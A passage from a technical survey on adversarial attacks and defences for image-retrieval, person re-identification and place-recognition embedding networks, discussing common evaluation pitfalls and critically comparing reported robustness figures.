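and for δ between 0 and 0.2 its slope is 2δ(1 − 9c). At δ = 0 the slope is zero for every c, so the search keeps raising c without effect. From δ = 0.001, any c above 1/9 moves the attack out to 0.2, where it stops. A tester can recognise the problem because every perturbation is zero and the accuracy under attack equals the clean accuracy. (Rounding errors can leave a tiny gradient, so some programs may escape by accident.)

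The usual fix is to start from a slightly noisy image. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020) does this for networks that find the same person in pictures from different cameras. Its Self Metric Attack adds random noise to an image and then pushes the embedding away from that of the clean image. With 15 steps and an l-infinity budget of 5/255, the attack reduced one network's mean average precision (mAP), which scores the whole ranking rather than only the first result, from 76.0% to 2.3%. The paper's other attack starts from the unaltered image because it measures distances to different images, and these have a gradient there.

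*Torchattacks* (2020) describes R+FGSM, a variant of single-step attacks that takes a random step of size α, computes the gradient, and then takes a gradient step of size ε − α.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a method for making a classifier's outputs more stable, runs into the same zero derivative and uses curvature instead. For an embedding network, the squared distance near the original image is approximately δᵀJᵀJδ, where δ is the perturbation and J is the network's Jacobian at that image. The best small perturbation of a given l2 length points in the direction in which this distance grows fastest. Power iteration finds that direction by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JᵀJ and rescaling it. If a network multiplies one pixel by 10 and another by 1, JᵀJ multiplies them by 100 and 1, so the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (60, 0.8), or (0.9999, 0.013) after rescaling. The gradient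 a tiny step along the vector from the original image gives the product up to a constant, so the program doesn't have to build the matrix. One round of power iteration was enough for good results on the paper's benchmarks.

A random start can also hinder the attack. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) studies an attack that reorders a few chosen search results while keeping the query's embedding near its original position. Random noise may move the embedding far from that position, and the optimiser can get stuck while moving it back, so this attack should start from a zero perturbation.

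When the references are other images, random starts are optional but still useful. Carlini and colleagues write that random starts can reduce the required distortion by 10%, and that at least ten starting points have proved effective. A minimum-norm attack has no budget to set the amount of noise, so FAB uses noise half the size of the best perturbation found so far, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

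### A training loss that is already zero

A simple way to attack a classifier is to raise its training loss. This often does nothing to an embedding network trained with the triplet loss, because the gradient is zero unless the triplet violates the margin α, according to *Deep Metric Learning with Angular Loss* (2017). The loss is max(0, Dₛ − Dₜ + α), where Dₛ is the distance to the correct class and Dₜ is the distance to a wrong one.

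The Carlini-Wagner margin has the opposite sign. It is max(Dₜ − Dₛ, 0) when κ = 0, and the attack lowers it. The table compares the two for α = 0.2, using unsquared distances.

| Input | Dₛ | Dₜ | Training loss, which the attack raises | Carlini-Wagner margin, which the attack lowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidently correct | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0, no gradient | 0.7, has a gradient |
| Narrowly correct | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1, has a gradient | 0.1, has a gradient |
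| Already wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3, has a gradient | 0, no gradient |

The training loss is zero when the network classifies an input correctly by more than the margin, so the attack has no gradient to follow until the input is nearly or already misclassified. Starting from a small random perturbation doesn't help unless it happens to bring the input within the margin. The better a network separates its classes, the more inputs have zero loss, so a tester may mistake good training for robustness. The contrastive loss has the same problem with anchors from the wrong classes that lie beyond its margin.

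*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) avoids the problem by removing the max. Its attack increases the unclipped difference between the distance to the nearest correct image and the distance to the nearest wrong one, because clipping would leave the most confidently correct queries unattacked. This works well for a fixed-budget attack, but a minimum-norm attack needs the Carlini-Wagner margin so that it stops increasing the difference once the label has changed.

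Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, keep the hinge but write it for the attacker's goal. To push a candidate c down the results for a perturbed query q, they minimise

Σ max(0, D(q, x) − D(q, c)), summed over all other candidates x

Each term has a gradient until x overtakes c and is zero afterwards.

### Targets that go stale

To save time, many attacks choose the nearest anchors once, at the original input, and aim at them throughout. But other anchors can become nearer as the embedding moves.

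Suppose an input's embedding is at 0 on a line. Its own class has anchors at 1 and −1.2, and another class has one at −2. The nearest correct anchor is at 1, so the attack compares only the anchors at 1 and −2 and stops at −0.5, where they tie. But the other correct anchor is now only 0.7 away, so the label hasn't changed. The margin between the two compared anchors is already zero, so increasing c cannot move the embedding any farther. If the attack recomputed the nearest anchors, it would find a margin of 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 and continue to −1.6, where the label does change.

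Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack updates its reference samples at regular intervals, for example every 20 steps, while their 2019 attack kept them fixed. They recommend shortening the interval until the gain becomes negligible or the run takes too long. The table gives mean l2 distances on MNIST, with the success rate where it was below 100%.

| Model | 2019 attack, fixed references | 2020 attack, updated references |
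| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours of the pixels | 3.32 (97%) | 2.19 |
| Nearest neighbours in four network layers | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Nearest neighbours in one network layer | 2.10 (94%) | 1.52 |
| Nearest neighbours of compressed features | 2.01 | 1.26 |

The 2020 attack also had a new objective and additional starting points, so the improvement is not due to the updates alone. The difference was still large enough to reverse a comparison with an adversarially trained network, which the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean distance of 2.83 to fool. The pixel-based classifier looked more robust than that network by the older attack's figure of 3.32, but less robust by the newer attack's 2.19.

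Kira and colleagues compare each query with all its correct images but only five wrong ones, which they choose before the attack begins. As the query moves, a wrong image outside those five might become easier to reach, and running the attack for longer would not reveal this. On one dataset, they increased the number of steps from 100 to 500 and the measured accuracy stayed the same, but both runs used the same five wrong images for each query.

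### Shortcuts that save time

Attacks on large image collections are slow. Nordland, one of the collections that Kira and colleagues use, has 27,592 queries and as many stored images. They report that a 20-step attack on all the queries takes about 6.6 hours for one model and one budget. At the same speed per step, the 90,000 steps in Carlini's program would take about 3.4 years.

Attacking fewer queries is the safest way to save time. Kira and colleagues attack at most 1,000 per dataset, spaced evenly through the list. This adds a random error of about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error) if the true accuracy is 50%, but doesn't make the network look systematically stronger. On Nordland, this limit would reduce the attack time from 3.4 years to about 45 days.

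Weakening the attack on each query introduces a bias, and dropping the success checks is one way to weaken it. Each check finds the nearest anchor to determine whether a perturbation has worked. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses this check to adjust c and to save its best result. Suppose that success requires δ to be at least 0.5 and the optimiser alternates between 0.49 and 0.51. Without checks, a run that ends at 0.49 counts as a failure even though it succeeded one step earlier.

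Panum and colleagues switched off early stopping in their Carlini-Wagner attack because they considered the nearest-neighbour search computationally demanding. The search can take little computation if the program stores the anchors' embeddings in advance. Their largest test set has about 60,000 images, each with an embedding of 128 numbers, so one exact search takes about 8 million multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for one pass through the ResNet-50 network they used. Sitawarin and Wagner reduce the computation further by checking only every few steps, and they keep the smallest perturbation that has changed the label.

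Trying fewer values of c is riskier for an embedding network than for a classifier. If the margin m falls steadily to zero over a perturbation of length d, the required c is 2d²/m. The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is at most 4, so the margins are small, which makes the required c larger.

| | Starting margin m | Perturbation needed d | Required c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
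| Classifier | 14 logits | 4 | 2.3 |
| Embedding network | 0.6 in squared distance | 4 | 53 |

A search that tries c = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, as ARES does, would succeed on this classifier and fail on the embedding network, although both have an adversarial example at the same distance. The range of c therefore has to suit the scale of the distances between embeddings.

Another shortcut is to leave the distances out of the attack. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trains classifiers with an added triplet loss, but generates the training attacks from the classification loss alone because including the triplet term was inefficient. This may be acceptable for training, but such an attack would target the wrong output when used to test a system that decides by distance.

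### Forcing the attack into a fixed budget

Testers often want the accuracy at one budget ε so that they can compare Carlini-Wagner with PGD. If they project the perturbation back into the budget after every step, the attack is no longer suited to finding either the smallest successful perturbation or the strongest one within the budget.

The objective still penalizes the size of the perturbation, which keeps it small even when the budget allows a larger one. In the earlier one-pixel example, success required δ = 0.5, but with c = 0.3 the attack stopped at 0.3. With a budget of 0.6, the attack would still stop at 0.3 and fail, without the projection ever acting, while PGD would move to 0.6 and succeed. A large c makes the distance term unimportant, but then the attack is little more than PGD with Adam, and the projection disturbs Adam's momentum.

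Projection can also make the attack fail because it keeps every perturbation within the budget. Without projection, the attack can first find an error outside the budget and then shrink the perturbation until it fits.

Panum and colleagues used a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that projected at every step. On one adversarially trained network, this attack left R@1 at 40.6%, while PGD with the same budget reduced it to 26.4%. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 14.2% of the images. Projection may not be the only cause, because Panum and colleagues also disabled early stopping and warn that their settings may not have been optimal.

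It is better to run the attack without a budget and calculate the success rate at ε from the distances it finds, as Yang and colleagues do. In their tests of 15 face-recognition networks, an unprojected Carlini-Wagner attack found smaller median l2 perturbations than FGSM and two iterative gradient attacks on every network, though it had 100 steps per run and the iterative attacks had 20. A tester who needs the success rate at only one budget can use PGD with the distance margin.

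### Embeddings that depend on the batch

Programs usually process images in batches to save time. For most networks this doesn't affect the result, but SuperVLAD, one of the place-recognition models that Kira and colleagues test, has a component that compares all the images in a batch, so an image's embedding depends on the other images in its batch.

A simple network with the same property subtracts half the batch average from each value. Suppose a query has the value 1 and the system gives a wrong answer if the query's embedding is below 0.3. If the query is alone in the batch, its embedding is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer is right. If the batch also contains an image with the value 3, the average is 2 and the query's embedding is 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer is wrong even without a perturbation.

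When an image's embedding depends on the other images in its batch, an attack run in batches can succeed because of those images and then fail when the system sees the query alone. It can also fail in the batch but succeed alone. Perturbing one image changes the embeddings of the others, which can make the attacks on them easier or harder. Kira and colleagues avoid this by encoding every query and database image separately in all their attacks and tests. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using batch averages, causes the same problem in many other networks if the tester leaves it in training mode.

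### Counting success by the loss

Zhou and colleagues explain that an image's rank, like a label, has no useful gradient, so the attack needs a substitute objective, such as a distance or a sum of hinges. That objective can improve a great deal without changing the ranking.

Bouniot and colleagues describe two ways the attack can fail on a network that is not robust. It may pull a picture of one person towards a picture of another without moving it far enough from the first person's other pictures to displace them from the top results. Or it may push the picture away from the first person's other pictures in a direction where there are no pictures of anyone else, as in the plane example in the previous section.

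They also tested an older attack that pulls the embedding towards its opposite, −f(x). The table shows the mAP of a single network under that attack and under their Self Metric Attack. Both attacks took the same computing time and used no other images.

| Ranking by | No attack | Pull towards the opposite | Self Metric Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance | 76.0% | 43.7% | 2.3% |
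| Cosine similarity | 77.5% | 75.7% | 0.3% |

The network looks almost immune when it ranks by cosine similarity and is tested only with the older attack. This is probably because the straight line from f(x) to the target, −f(x), passes through zero. The attack's first steps shorten the embedding without turning it, which reduces the distance to the target but leaves the cosine similarity unchanged.

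The objective can also reach zero when the attack has not succeeded. In the example with anchors on a line, the margin reached zero at −0.5 while the system still gave the right label. A tester who counted zeros would count this as a success and underestimate the network's robustness. If the objective includes only five wrong images, the tester can also miss a success in which a sixth wrong image ranks first. Kira and colleagues therefore use the objective only to guide the attack, and count a success only if no correct image ranks first when they compare the perturbed query with the whole database.

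The choice of ranking score also affects how successful the attack appears. At each correct image in the ranking, average precision measures the share of results up to and including that image that are correct, then averages these shares. mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries. Suppose a query's ten correct images fill the top ten places, and an attack puts one wrong image ahead of them. R@1 for that query falls from 100% to 0%, but average precision falls only to 80%, even though the attack has completely succeeded if the system acts on the first result alone.

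## How robust are image-retrieval models under these attacks?

An ordinary image-retrieval network loses nearly all its accuracy when an attacker shifts each pixel by at most a few brightness steps. Adversarial training recovers part of that accuracy but usually worsens results on unaltered images. Almost all the evidence comes from PGD attacks. Panum and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, but at the same budget it succeeded on far fewer queries than PGD.

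### Five steps of PGD

Panum and colleagues used four collections of images:

- CUB200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.
- CARS196 has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models.
- Stanford Online Products (SOP) has 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products from eBay listings.
- VisualPhish has 10,558 screenshots of well-known brands' websites and of phishing pages that imitate them.

For each network, Panum and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 128 numbers, and scaled every embedding to length 1. For birds, cars and products, they trained on half the classes and tested on the other half, so the networks had to match species, car models and products that were not in the half used for training.

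Their PGD attack started at a random point within the budget and took five steps, each two-fifths the size of the budget. To favour the attacker, they computed each query's loss using its nearest image of the same class. The table gives R@1 in per cent for networks trained with the contrastive loss. The l-infinity budget is 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

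| Collection | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, PGD | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB200-2011 | 59.1 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 20.3 |
| CARS196 | 74.0 | 1.4 | 72.1 | 35.7 |
| SOP | 71.8 | 0.7 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
| VisualPhish | 78.2 | 35.7 | 76.8 | 56.7 |

Undefended networks trained with the triplet loss did no better. Their R@1 under attack was 4.0% on the birds, 0.7% on the cars, 0.2% on the products and 20.8% on VisualPhish. Panum and colleagues suspect that the VisualPhish figures are higher because of the nature of the images. The training loss clearly matters too, since it changed the VisualPhish result by 15 points. An attack with more than five steps might have lowered both VisualPhish figures.

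For the defended networks, Panum and colleagues attacked images during training with R+FGSM, which needs only one gradient step and is much faster than PGD. They perturbed only the positives, because training can become unstable if the distances to negatives get too small. They report improvements of 5-fold to 76-fold, but the largest ratio owes much to the 0.7% it starts from. (Their text once gives the defended figure for SOP as 56.3%, apparently with two digits swapped.)

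### The Carlini-Wagner test

Panum and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on networks they had adversarially trained under the l2 norm. The table compares the attack with PGD at an l2 budget of 4, again using R@1 in per cent.

| Collection | Contrastive, no attack | Contrastive, PGD | Contrastive, Carlini-Wagner | Triplet, no attack | Triplet, PGD | Triplet, Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
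| CUB200-2011 | 55.6 | 26.4 | 40.6 | 55.9 | 27.2 | 42.0 |
| CARS196 | 71.6 | 37.2 | 58.7 | 71.6 | 37.0 | 59.6 |
| SOP | 66.3 | 51.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 37.7 | 54.5 |
| VisualPhish | 76.0 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 55.1 | 68.7 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack lowered R@1 less than PGD did on all eight networks, with drops 21% to 51% as large. On SOP with the contrastive loss, R@1 fell by 3.1 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack and by 14.7 points under PGD.

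The lower of the two figures is the better measure of robustness. Every perturbation that PGD used had an l2 norm of at most 4, so the Carlini-Wagner attack could have used it too, with the same effect on the network. Panum and colleagues take these results as a sign that their defence also works against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the difference between the figures shows how often the attack's search failed to find a perturbation that would have worked. With the contrastive loss, it failed on at least 21.5% of queries for the cars and 11.6% for the products.

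The likely causes, described in the previous section, are projection at every step, the lack of early stopping and poorly chosen settings. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, partly because Panum and colleagues ran the attack only on defended networks. At the same budget, PGD cut R@1 on the undefended bird network to 8.6%. If they had run the Carlini-Wagner attack on that network too and R@1 had stayed much higher, the attack would clearly have been at fault.

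The Carlini-Wagner figures from Panum and colleagues are upper bounds on R@1, both under a well-run Carlini-Wagner attack and under the best possible attack, although the paper calls them a lower bound on robustness to Carlini-Wagner. With better settings, the attack would mislead more queries, and R@1 on the birds would fall below 40.6%. PGD's 26.4% is also an upper bound on R@1 under the best possible attack. Counting a query as robust only if both attacks failed on it would give 26.4% or less.

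A real lower bound on robustness requires a proof. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) smooths a retrieval network to limit how much a small change to the query can change the retrieval scores. It uses that limit to calculate an l2 radius around the query within which no perturbation can affect R@1.

### Training on hard examples without collapse

Adversarial training for classifiers uses the worst perturbation it can find within the budget. With the triplet loss, this tends to make the network collapse, giving every image almost the same embedding, much as the hardest negatives did in FaceNet's training. Early defences avoided collapse by training against a weaker attack. One of them, the anti-collapse triplet (ACT) of Zhou, Wang and colleagues, pulls the embeddings of a positive and a negative together and trains the network to separate them again.

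Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, instead control how far the training attack goes. They define the hardness of a triplet as

H = distance from reference to positive − distance from reference to negative

and perturb all three images to minimise

max(0, target hardness − H)²

The attack stops as soon as the triplet reaches a target hardness. Hardness, H, is the reference image's distance to the positive minus its distance to the negative. Suppose these distances are 0.8 and 1.1, so H is −0.3. With a margin of 0.2, the triplet loss is zero and the triplet contributes nothing to training. If the target hardness is −0.1, the attack raises the loss to 0.1. Without a target, the attack would push H toward its maximum of 2, where the positive lies on the opposite side of the sphere from the reference and the negative coincides with it.

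The target also rises during training. In Zhou and Patel's main version, it equals minus the loss from the previous training step, with a minimum of −0.2. For example, as the loss falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the target rises from −0.15 to −0.05. Training therefore uses mild perturbations while the network is still learning to tell classes apart, and stronger ones later.

The empirical robustness score (ERS) measures robustness by combining nine attacks. Some raise or lower chosen results in the ranking, while others push an embedding away from its starting point or pull unrelated images together. All nine use PGD with 32 steps and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and none is a Carlini-Wagner attack. The next table shows R@1 without an attack, followed by the ERS. All the networks are ResNet-18s, and the defended ones were trained with a 32-step attack.

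| Collection | Undefended | ACT | Zhou and Patel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB200-2011 | 53.9% / 3.8 | 27.5% / 33.9 | 34.9% / 36.0 |
| CARS196 | 62.5% / 3.6 | 43.4% / 38.6 | 60.2% / 46.0 |
| SOP | 62.9% / 4.0 | 47.5% / 50.8 | 46.8% / 61.6 |

Zhou and Patel's defence is more robust than ACT on every collection. It lowers clean R@1 by between 2.3 points (on the cars) and 19 points (on the birds). They acknowledge that their high clean R@1 comes largely from how they choose triplets, although ACT was less robust than their defence even with triplets chosen the same way.

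### A useless network with a good score

A collapsed network can get as high an ERS as a working one. In one of Zhou and Patel's experiments on the birds, a constant target hardness of 0 made the network collapse, and its R@1 without any attack was 0.8%. Its ERS was still 29.7, compared with 29.6 for a working network from the same series.

The published figures fit a plain average of ten measurements, each rescaled so that 100 is best. Some of them show where the collapsed network gets its points:

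| | Working network | Collapsed network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R@1 without attack | 38.4% | 0.8% |
| R@1 after an attack pushes the embedding away | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Points for how little the embedding moved | 63.9 | 100 |
| Points for stopping a perturbed query from promoting a chosen result | 21.6 | 84.0 |
| ERS | 29.6 | 29.7 |

The robustness score is meaningful only alongside the clean R@1, because a model can score well while retrieving badly. An attacker cannot move the embeddings of a model that gives every image the same one, and cannot easily steer a ranking that is already arbitrary.

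Averaging over attacks also hides the worst case. Zhou and Patel's best-known configuration for the bird dataset kept an R@1 of 27.3% when the attack pulled the query towards its nearest wrong match, 17.9% when it pushed the embedding away from its starting point, and 16.7% when it pulled wrong matches closer and pushed correct ones away. An attacker can choose among these for each query, so the robust R@1 is at most 16.7%, and lower if some queries that survive the third attack fail under another. Zhou and Patel argue that a model that resists this collection of attacks should be robust in general because adversarial training does not mask gradients, but that has to be tested for each trained network.

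In *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier defences still train against attacks that are too weak. Their method, CA-TRIDE, perturbs the reference image separately from the other images in the triplet. This probably helps because an attack on all three images can reach a given hardness by changing each one slightly, whereas an attacker who controls only the query has to get the whole effect from one image. CA-TRIDE also measures how close the network is to collapse and accounts for this when computing the perturbations.

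Tian and colleagues identify two drawbacks of the existing robustness metric and propose a new one. They report that CA-TRIDE outperforms earlier defences on both metrics across three datasets.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, Paket and Baytaş (2024) try to avoid the computation that repeated attacks require. They attack a trained network once and use the resulting images to learn a mapping from its embeddings to more robust ones. A fair test has to attack the network and the mapping together, because perturbations made for the original network may not be the most damaging ones for the combination.

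### An ensemble that votes

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, Ke (2025) proposes a defence for clustering, a task that earlier work had left out, in which a system groups unlabelled images by their embeddings. Clustering has no stored anchors, so an attacker may be able to alter both images in a pair that the system compares.

Ke's defence trains several networks, each on all but one part of the training data. During training, it uses the sum of all the networks' gradients to create adversarial images, then trains each network on them. At test time, the networks vote on the label. The tests used ten-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and did not include a Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives R@1 in per cent for MobileNetV2, a small image network.

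| Collection | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, PGD | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Ensemble, no attack | Ensemble, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB200-2011 | 53.3 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 52.8 | 24.0 |
| CARS196 | 51.4 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 54.7 | 22.8 |
| In-Shop (clothing) | 61.0 | 16.3 | 38.1 | 58.7 | 43.2 |

The attack looks weak. It left 7.2% of the bird queries correct on an undefended network, whereas two of Zhou and Patel's attacks left none correct at the same budget. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks differ, but Ke also found that R@1 kept falling as the number of steps increased, so ten steps were too few to find the worst perturbations.

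Ke chose the vote over averaging the embeddings because averaging is differentiable and might help an attacker. But a vote with no useful gradient is a form of gradient masking. An attacker can get around it by following the networks' summed gradients, as Ke's own training attack does, then checking the result against the vote.

In an ablation, three separately trained networks with a vote kept an R@1 of 17.9% on the bird images, almost the same as one adversarially trained network. It is worth checking whether those three were also adversarially trained. If so, the vote added almost nothing; otherwise, the vote alone more than doubled the undefended R@1, and a blocked gradient would be a likely reason.

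### Person re-identification

Networks that find the same person in pictures from different cameras usually train with a classifier on top, which the system discards before use. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, show that discarding it can also remove some of the robustness. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then retrained only its classifier on clean images. Accuracy without an attack rose from 87.3% to 88.1%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 50.8%.

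Their defence uses an image generator to add pictures of people who appear rarely in the training data, and trains the embedding network to give attacked and clean pictures embeddings that a second network cannot tell apart. They tested it with three attacks, each with 16 steps: an iterative gradient sign attack on distances, the Self Metric Attack, and the Furthest-Negative Attack, which pulls a picture towards the most distant other person. They did not run the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives mAP in per cent for a ResNet-50 on the Market-1501 collection, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

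| Training | No attack | Furthest-Negative | Self Metric | Iterative gradient sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 78.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training, figures from an earlier paper | 69.7 | 8.6 | 22.9 | 18.0 |
| Adversarial training, new run | 67.2 | 28.4 | 45.4 | 34.0 |
| Full defence | 68.5 | 32.0 | 50.1 | 37.6 |

The paper's main comparison uses the earlier figures, against which the full defence appears to gain 23 points under the Furthest-Negative Attack. Against the new run of adversarial training, it gains 3.6 points. Reducing that baseline's batch size from 64 to 32 images adds 2.3 points by itself, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report the best of three runs for each experiment. Most of the apparent progress therefore comes from differences in training or testing that the comparison does not isolate.

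All three attacks reduce the undefended network's score to almost zero, but the defended network's score varies by up to 18 points depending on the attack, so the choice of attack matters more after training. A tester who chose the Self Metric Attack because it worked well on the undefended network would report a score of 50.1% for the defended one instead of 32.0%.

The defence also transfers poorly to new cameras. A defended network trained on Market-1501 and tested on another collection, DukeMTMC, had an mAP of 19.1% without an attack and 6.2% under the Furthest-Negative Attack. The undefended network reached only 15.1% on DukeMTMC without an attack, so much of this weakness is unrelated to robustness.

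### Retrieval with large pretrained encoders

Some retrieval tasks are easier to defend. *ARIA* (2022) studies image attribution, in which a system matches a picture found online to its original in a trusted database. With two million unrelated images in the database, the main baseline had a recall of 80.1% without an attack and 0.0% under attack. A network trained at a budget of 4/255 reached 91.6% without an attack and 85.1% under attack. Image attribution is probably easier to defend because a query and its original are versions of the same picture, whereas two photographs of the same bird species may have little in common.

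For general-purpose encoders such as CLIP, several methods fine-tune the whole image encoder on adversarial examples. TeCoA uses a loss that requires labels. FARE needs none, since it only keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image:

minimise ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and f is the new one. LORE, a later method, turns this closeness into an explicit constraint and also applies it to DINOv2.

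*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* compares robust CLIP encoders with other models on retrieval. Under attack, mAP was close to zero for both ordinary CLIP and DreamSim, a network designed to measure how similar two pictures look. The robust encoders kept a much higher mAP with a small loss on clean images, and the FARE version did best. When query images from a set of everyday photographs were perturbed with a budget of 4/255, the robust encoder still retrieved pictures with the right content, while DreamSim did not.

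The attacks in these tests only push the query's embedding away from its starting point, which is enough to ruin the ranking of an undefended encoder. An attacker can move a robust encoder's embedding only a little, so the direction matters more, and an attack aimed at the nearest wrong image might lower the mAP further.

### Place recognition with DINOv2

Robots and vehicles use place recognition to estimate where they are, by finding the most similar picture in a database of known locations. Kira and colleagues tested two current models built on DINOv2, SuperVLAD and BoQ, with an attack aimed directly at the ranking. For a perturbed query x′, the attack raises the score

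s(x′) = 0.1 + distance to the nearest correct image − distance to the nearest wrong image

and the query loses its correct first result once s exceeds 0.1. If the nearest correct image is 0.5 away and the nearest wrong one 0.9, s is −0.3, and the attack has to raise it by more than 0.4. Apart from the constant, this is the Carlini-Wagner distance margin with its sign reversed, so the attack is the retrieval counterpart of PGD with the CW loss.

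Without an attack, SuperVLAD and BoQ had an R@1 between 68.9% and 93.7% on four collections of street and railway scenes. Twenty attack steps with a budget of 1/255 reduced R@1 to 0.0% for SuperVLAD on all four collections and to at most 0.2% for BoQ.

Kira and colleagues then fine-tuned both models with a method called ARAFT, which adds two terms to the original training loss. One is FARE's closeness to the frozen model. The other asks an attacked query to rank a correct image above the five nearest wrong ones, using a smooth version of the rank:

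soft rank = 1 + Σ σ((distance to the correct image − distance to wrong image n) / 0.05)

where σ is the sigmoid. If the correct image is at distance 0.6 and the wrong ones are at 0.5, 0.65, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the soft rank is 1 + 0.88 + 0.27 + 0.02, with almost nothing from the last two images. The total is 2.17, close to the true rank of 2, but it changes smoothly with the distances and so provides a gradient.

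This formula uses the correct image farthest from the query. Protecting the nearest one would be enough for a correct answer, but the loss on most queries would soon be almost zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Using the farthest one raised SuperVLAD's R@1 at 4/255 from 10.3% to 14.8% on MSLS (street scenes) and from 42.9% to 50.1% on Pitts30k (city views).

Fine-tuning of this kind improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so Kira and colleagues set a limit in advance: a loss of at most 5 points of clean R@1 on their validation images. Within that limit, ARAFT reached an average R@1 under attack of 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ. No version of plain adversarial training, which lacks the tie to the frozen model, stayed within the limit, and it overtook ARAFT only after losing 13 to 14 points. The table shows the mean R@1 (%) over the four test collections for the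 most robust version of each.

| Model and training | No attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperVLAD, as released | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD, plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ, as released | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BoQ, plain adversarial training | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

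ARAFT keeps about ten more points of clean R@1 than plain adversarial training and is as robust at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but plain adversarial training is more robust at 4/255.

The averages also combine very different results across collections. On Pitts30k, ARAFT lowered SuperVLAD's R@1 without an attack by only 1.6 points, and R@1 at 4/255 was 50.1%. On Nordland, which shows one railway line in different seasons, ARAFT lowered R@1 without an attack by 17 points, and R@1 at 4/255 was 3.7%. Fine-tuning without any attacks lowered R@1 on Nordland by 6.5 points, so part of the 17-point drop comes from the new training data.

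Kira and colleagues ran four checks for gradient masking on the ARAFT version of SuperVLAD:

- They compared a 20-step attack with a 100-step attack that adapts its step size. The results at 4/255 agreed within 0.4 points on every collection.
- On MSLS, they ran the longer attack with 500 steps, and separately with three restarts. Neither changed R@1.
- They raised the budget to about 32/255, and R@1 fell to 0.0%.
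- They checked that R@1 never rose as the budget increased. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a rise would have meant that the attack was failing.

These results make it unlikely that the attack was getting stuck, and they are much better evidence than Panum and colleagues gave for their Carlini-Wagner test. But every check relies on the same five preselected wrong images for each query, a limitation described in the previous section. Kira and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no gradient-free or transfer attacks on the ARAFT models and did not repeat the checks on BoQ.

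They did not run a Carlini-Wagner attack either. A budget of 1/255 already leaves the released models with almost no correct results, and an ordinary image file cannot store a smaller change to a pixel value. A minimum-norm attack such as Carlini-Wagner, under the l0 or l2 norm, could help show how many pixels an attacker has to change by that one step, which a fixed-budget attack cannot show.

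## How robust are face and speaker recognition under these attacks?

Undefended face-recognition networks fail when an attacker changes a typical pixel value by less than one brightness step out of 255. Undefended speaker-recognition networks fail when an attacker adds noise with at most about 3% of the speech's amplitude. Adversarial training makes face networks harder to fool but also causes many more errors on unaltered photographs.

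### How verification is tested

Testers measure verification on pairs of inputs. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs, comes with a standard list of 6,000 pairs, half of which show the same person. Yang and colleagues choose each network's threshold on the unaltered pairs and keep it fixed while the attack perturbs one photograph in each pair. They use same-person pairs to test dodging and different-person pairs to test impersonation.

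A tester needs both results because raising the threshold makes dodging harder and impersonation easier without changing the network at all.

Yang and colleagues report the median smallest perturbation, which is the budget at which an attack succeeds on half the pairs. For FGSM and the iterative gradient attacks, they raise the budget until the attack succeeds, then narrow down the smallest budget that works in ten more rounds. An iterative attack with 20 steps per run therefore takes more than 200 steps per pair.

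### Fifteen undefended face networks

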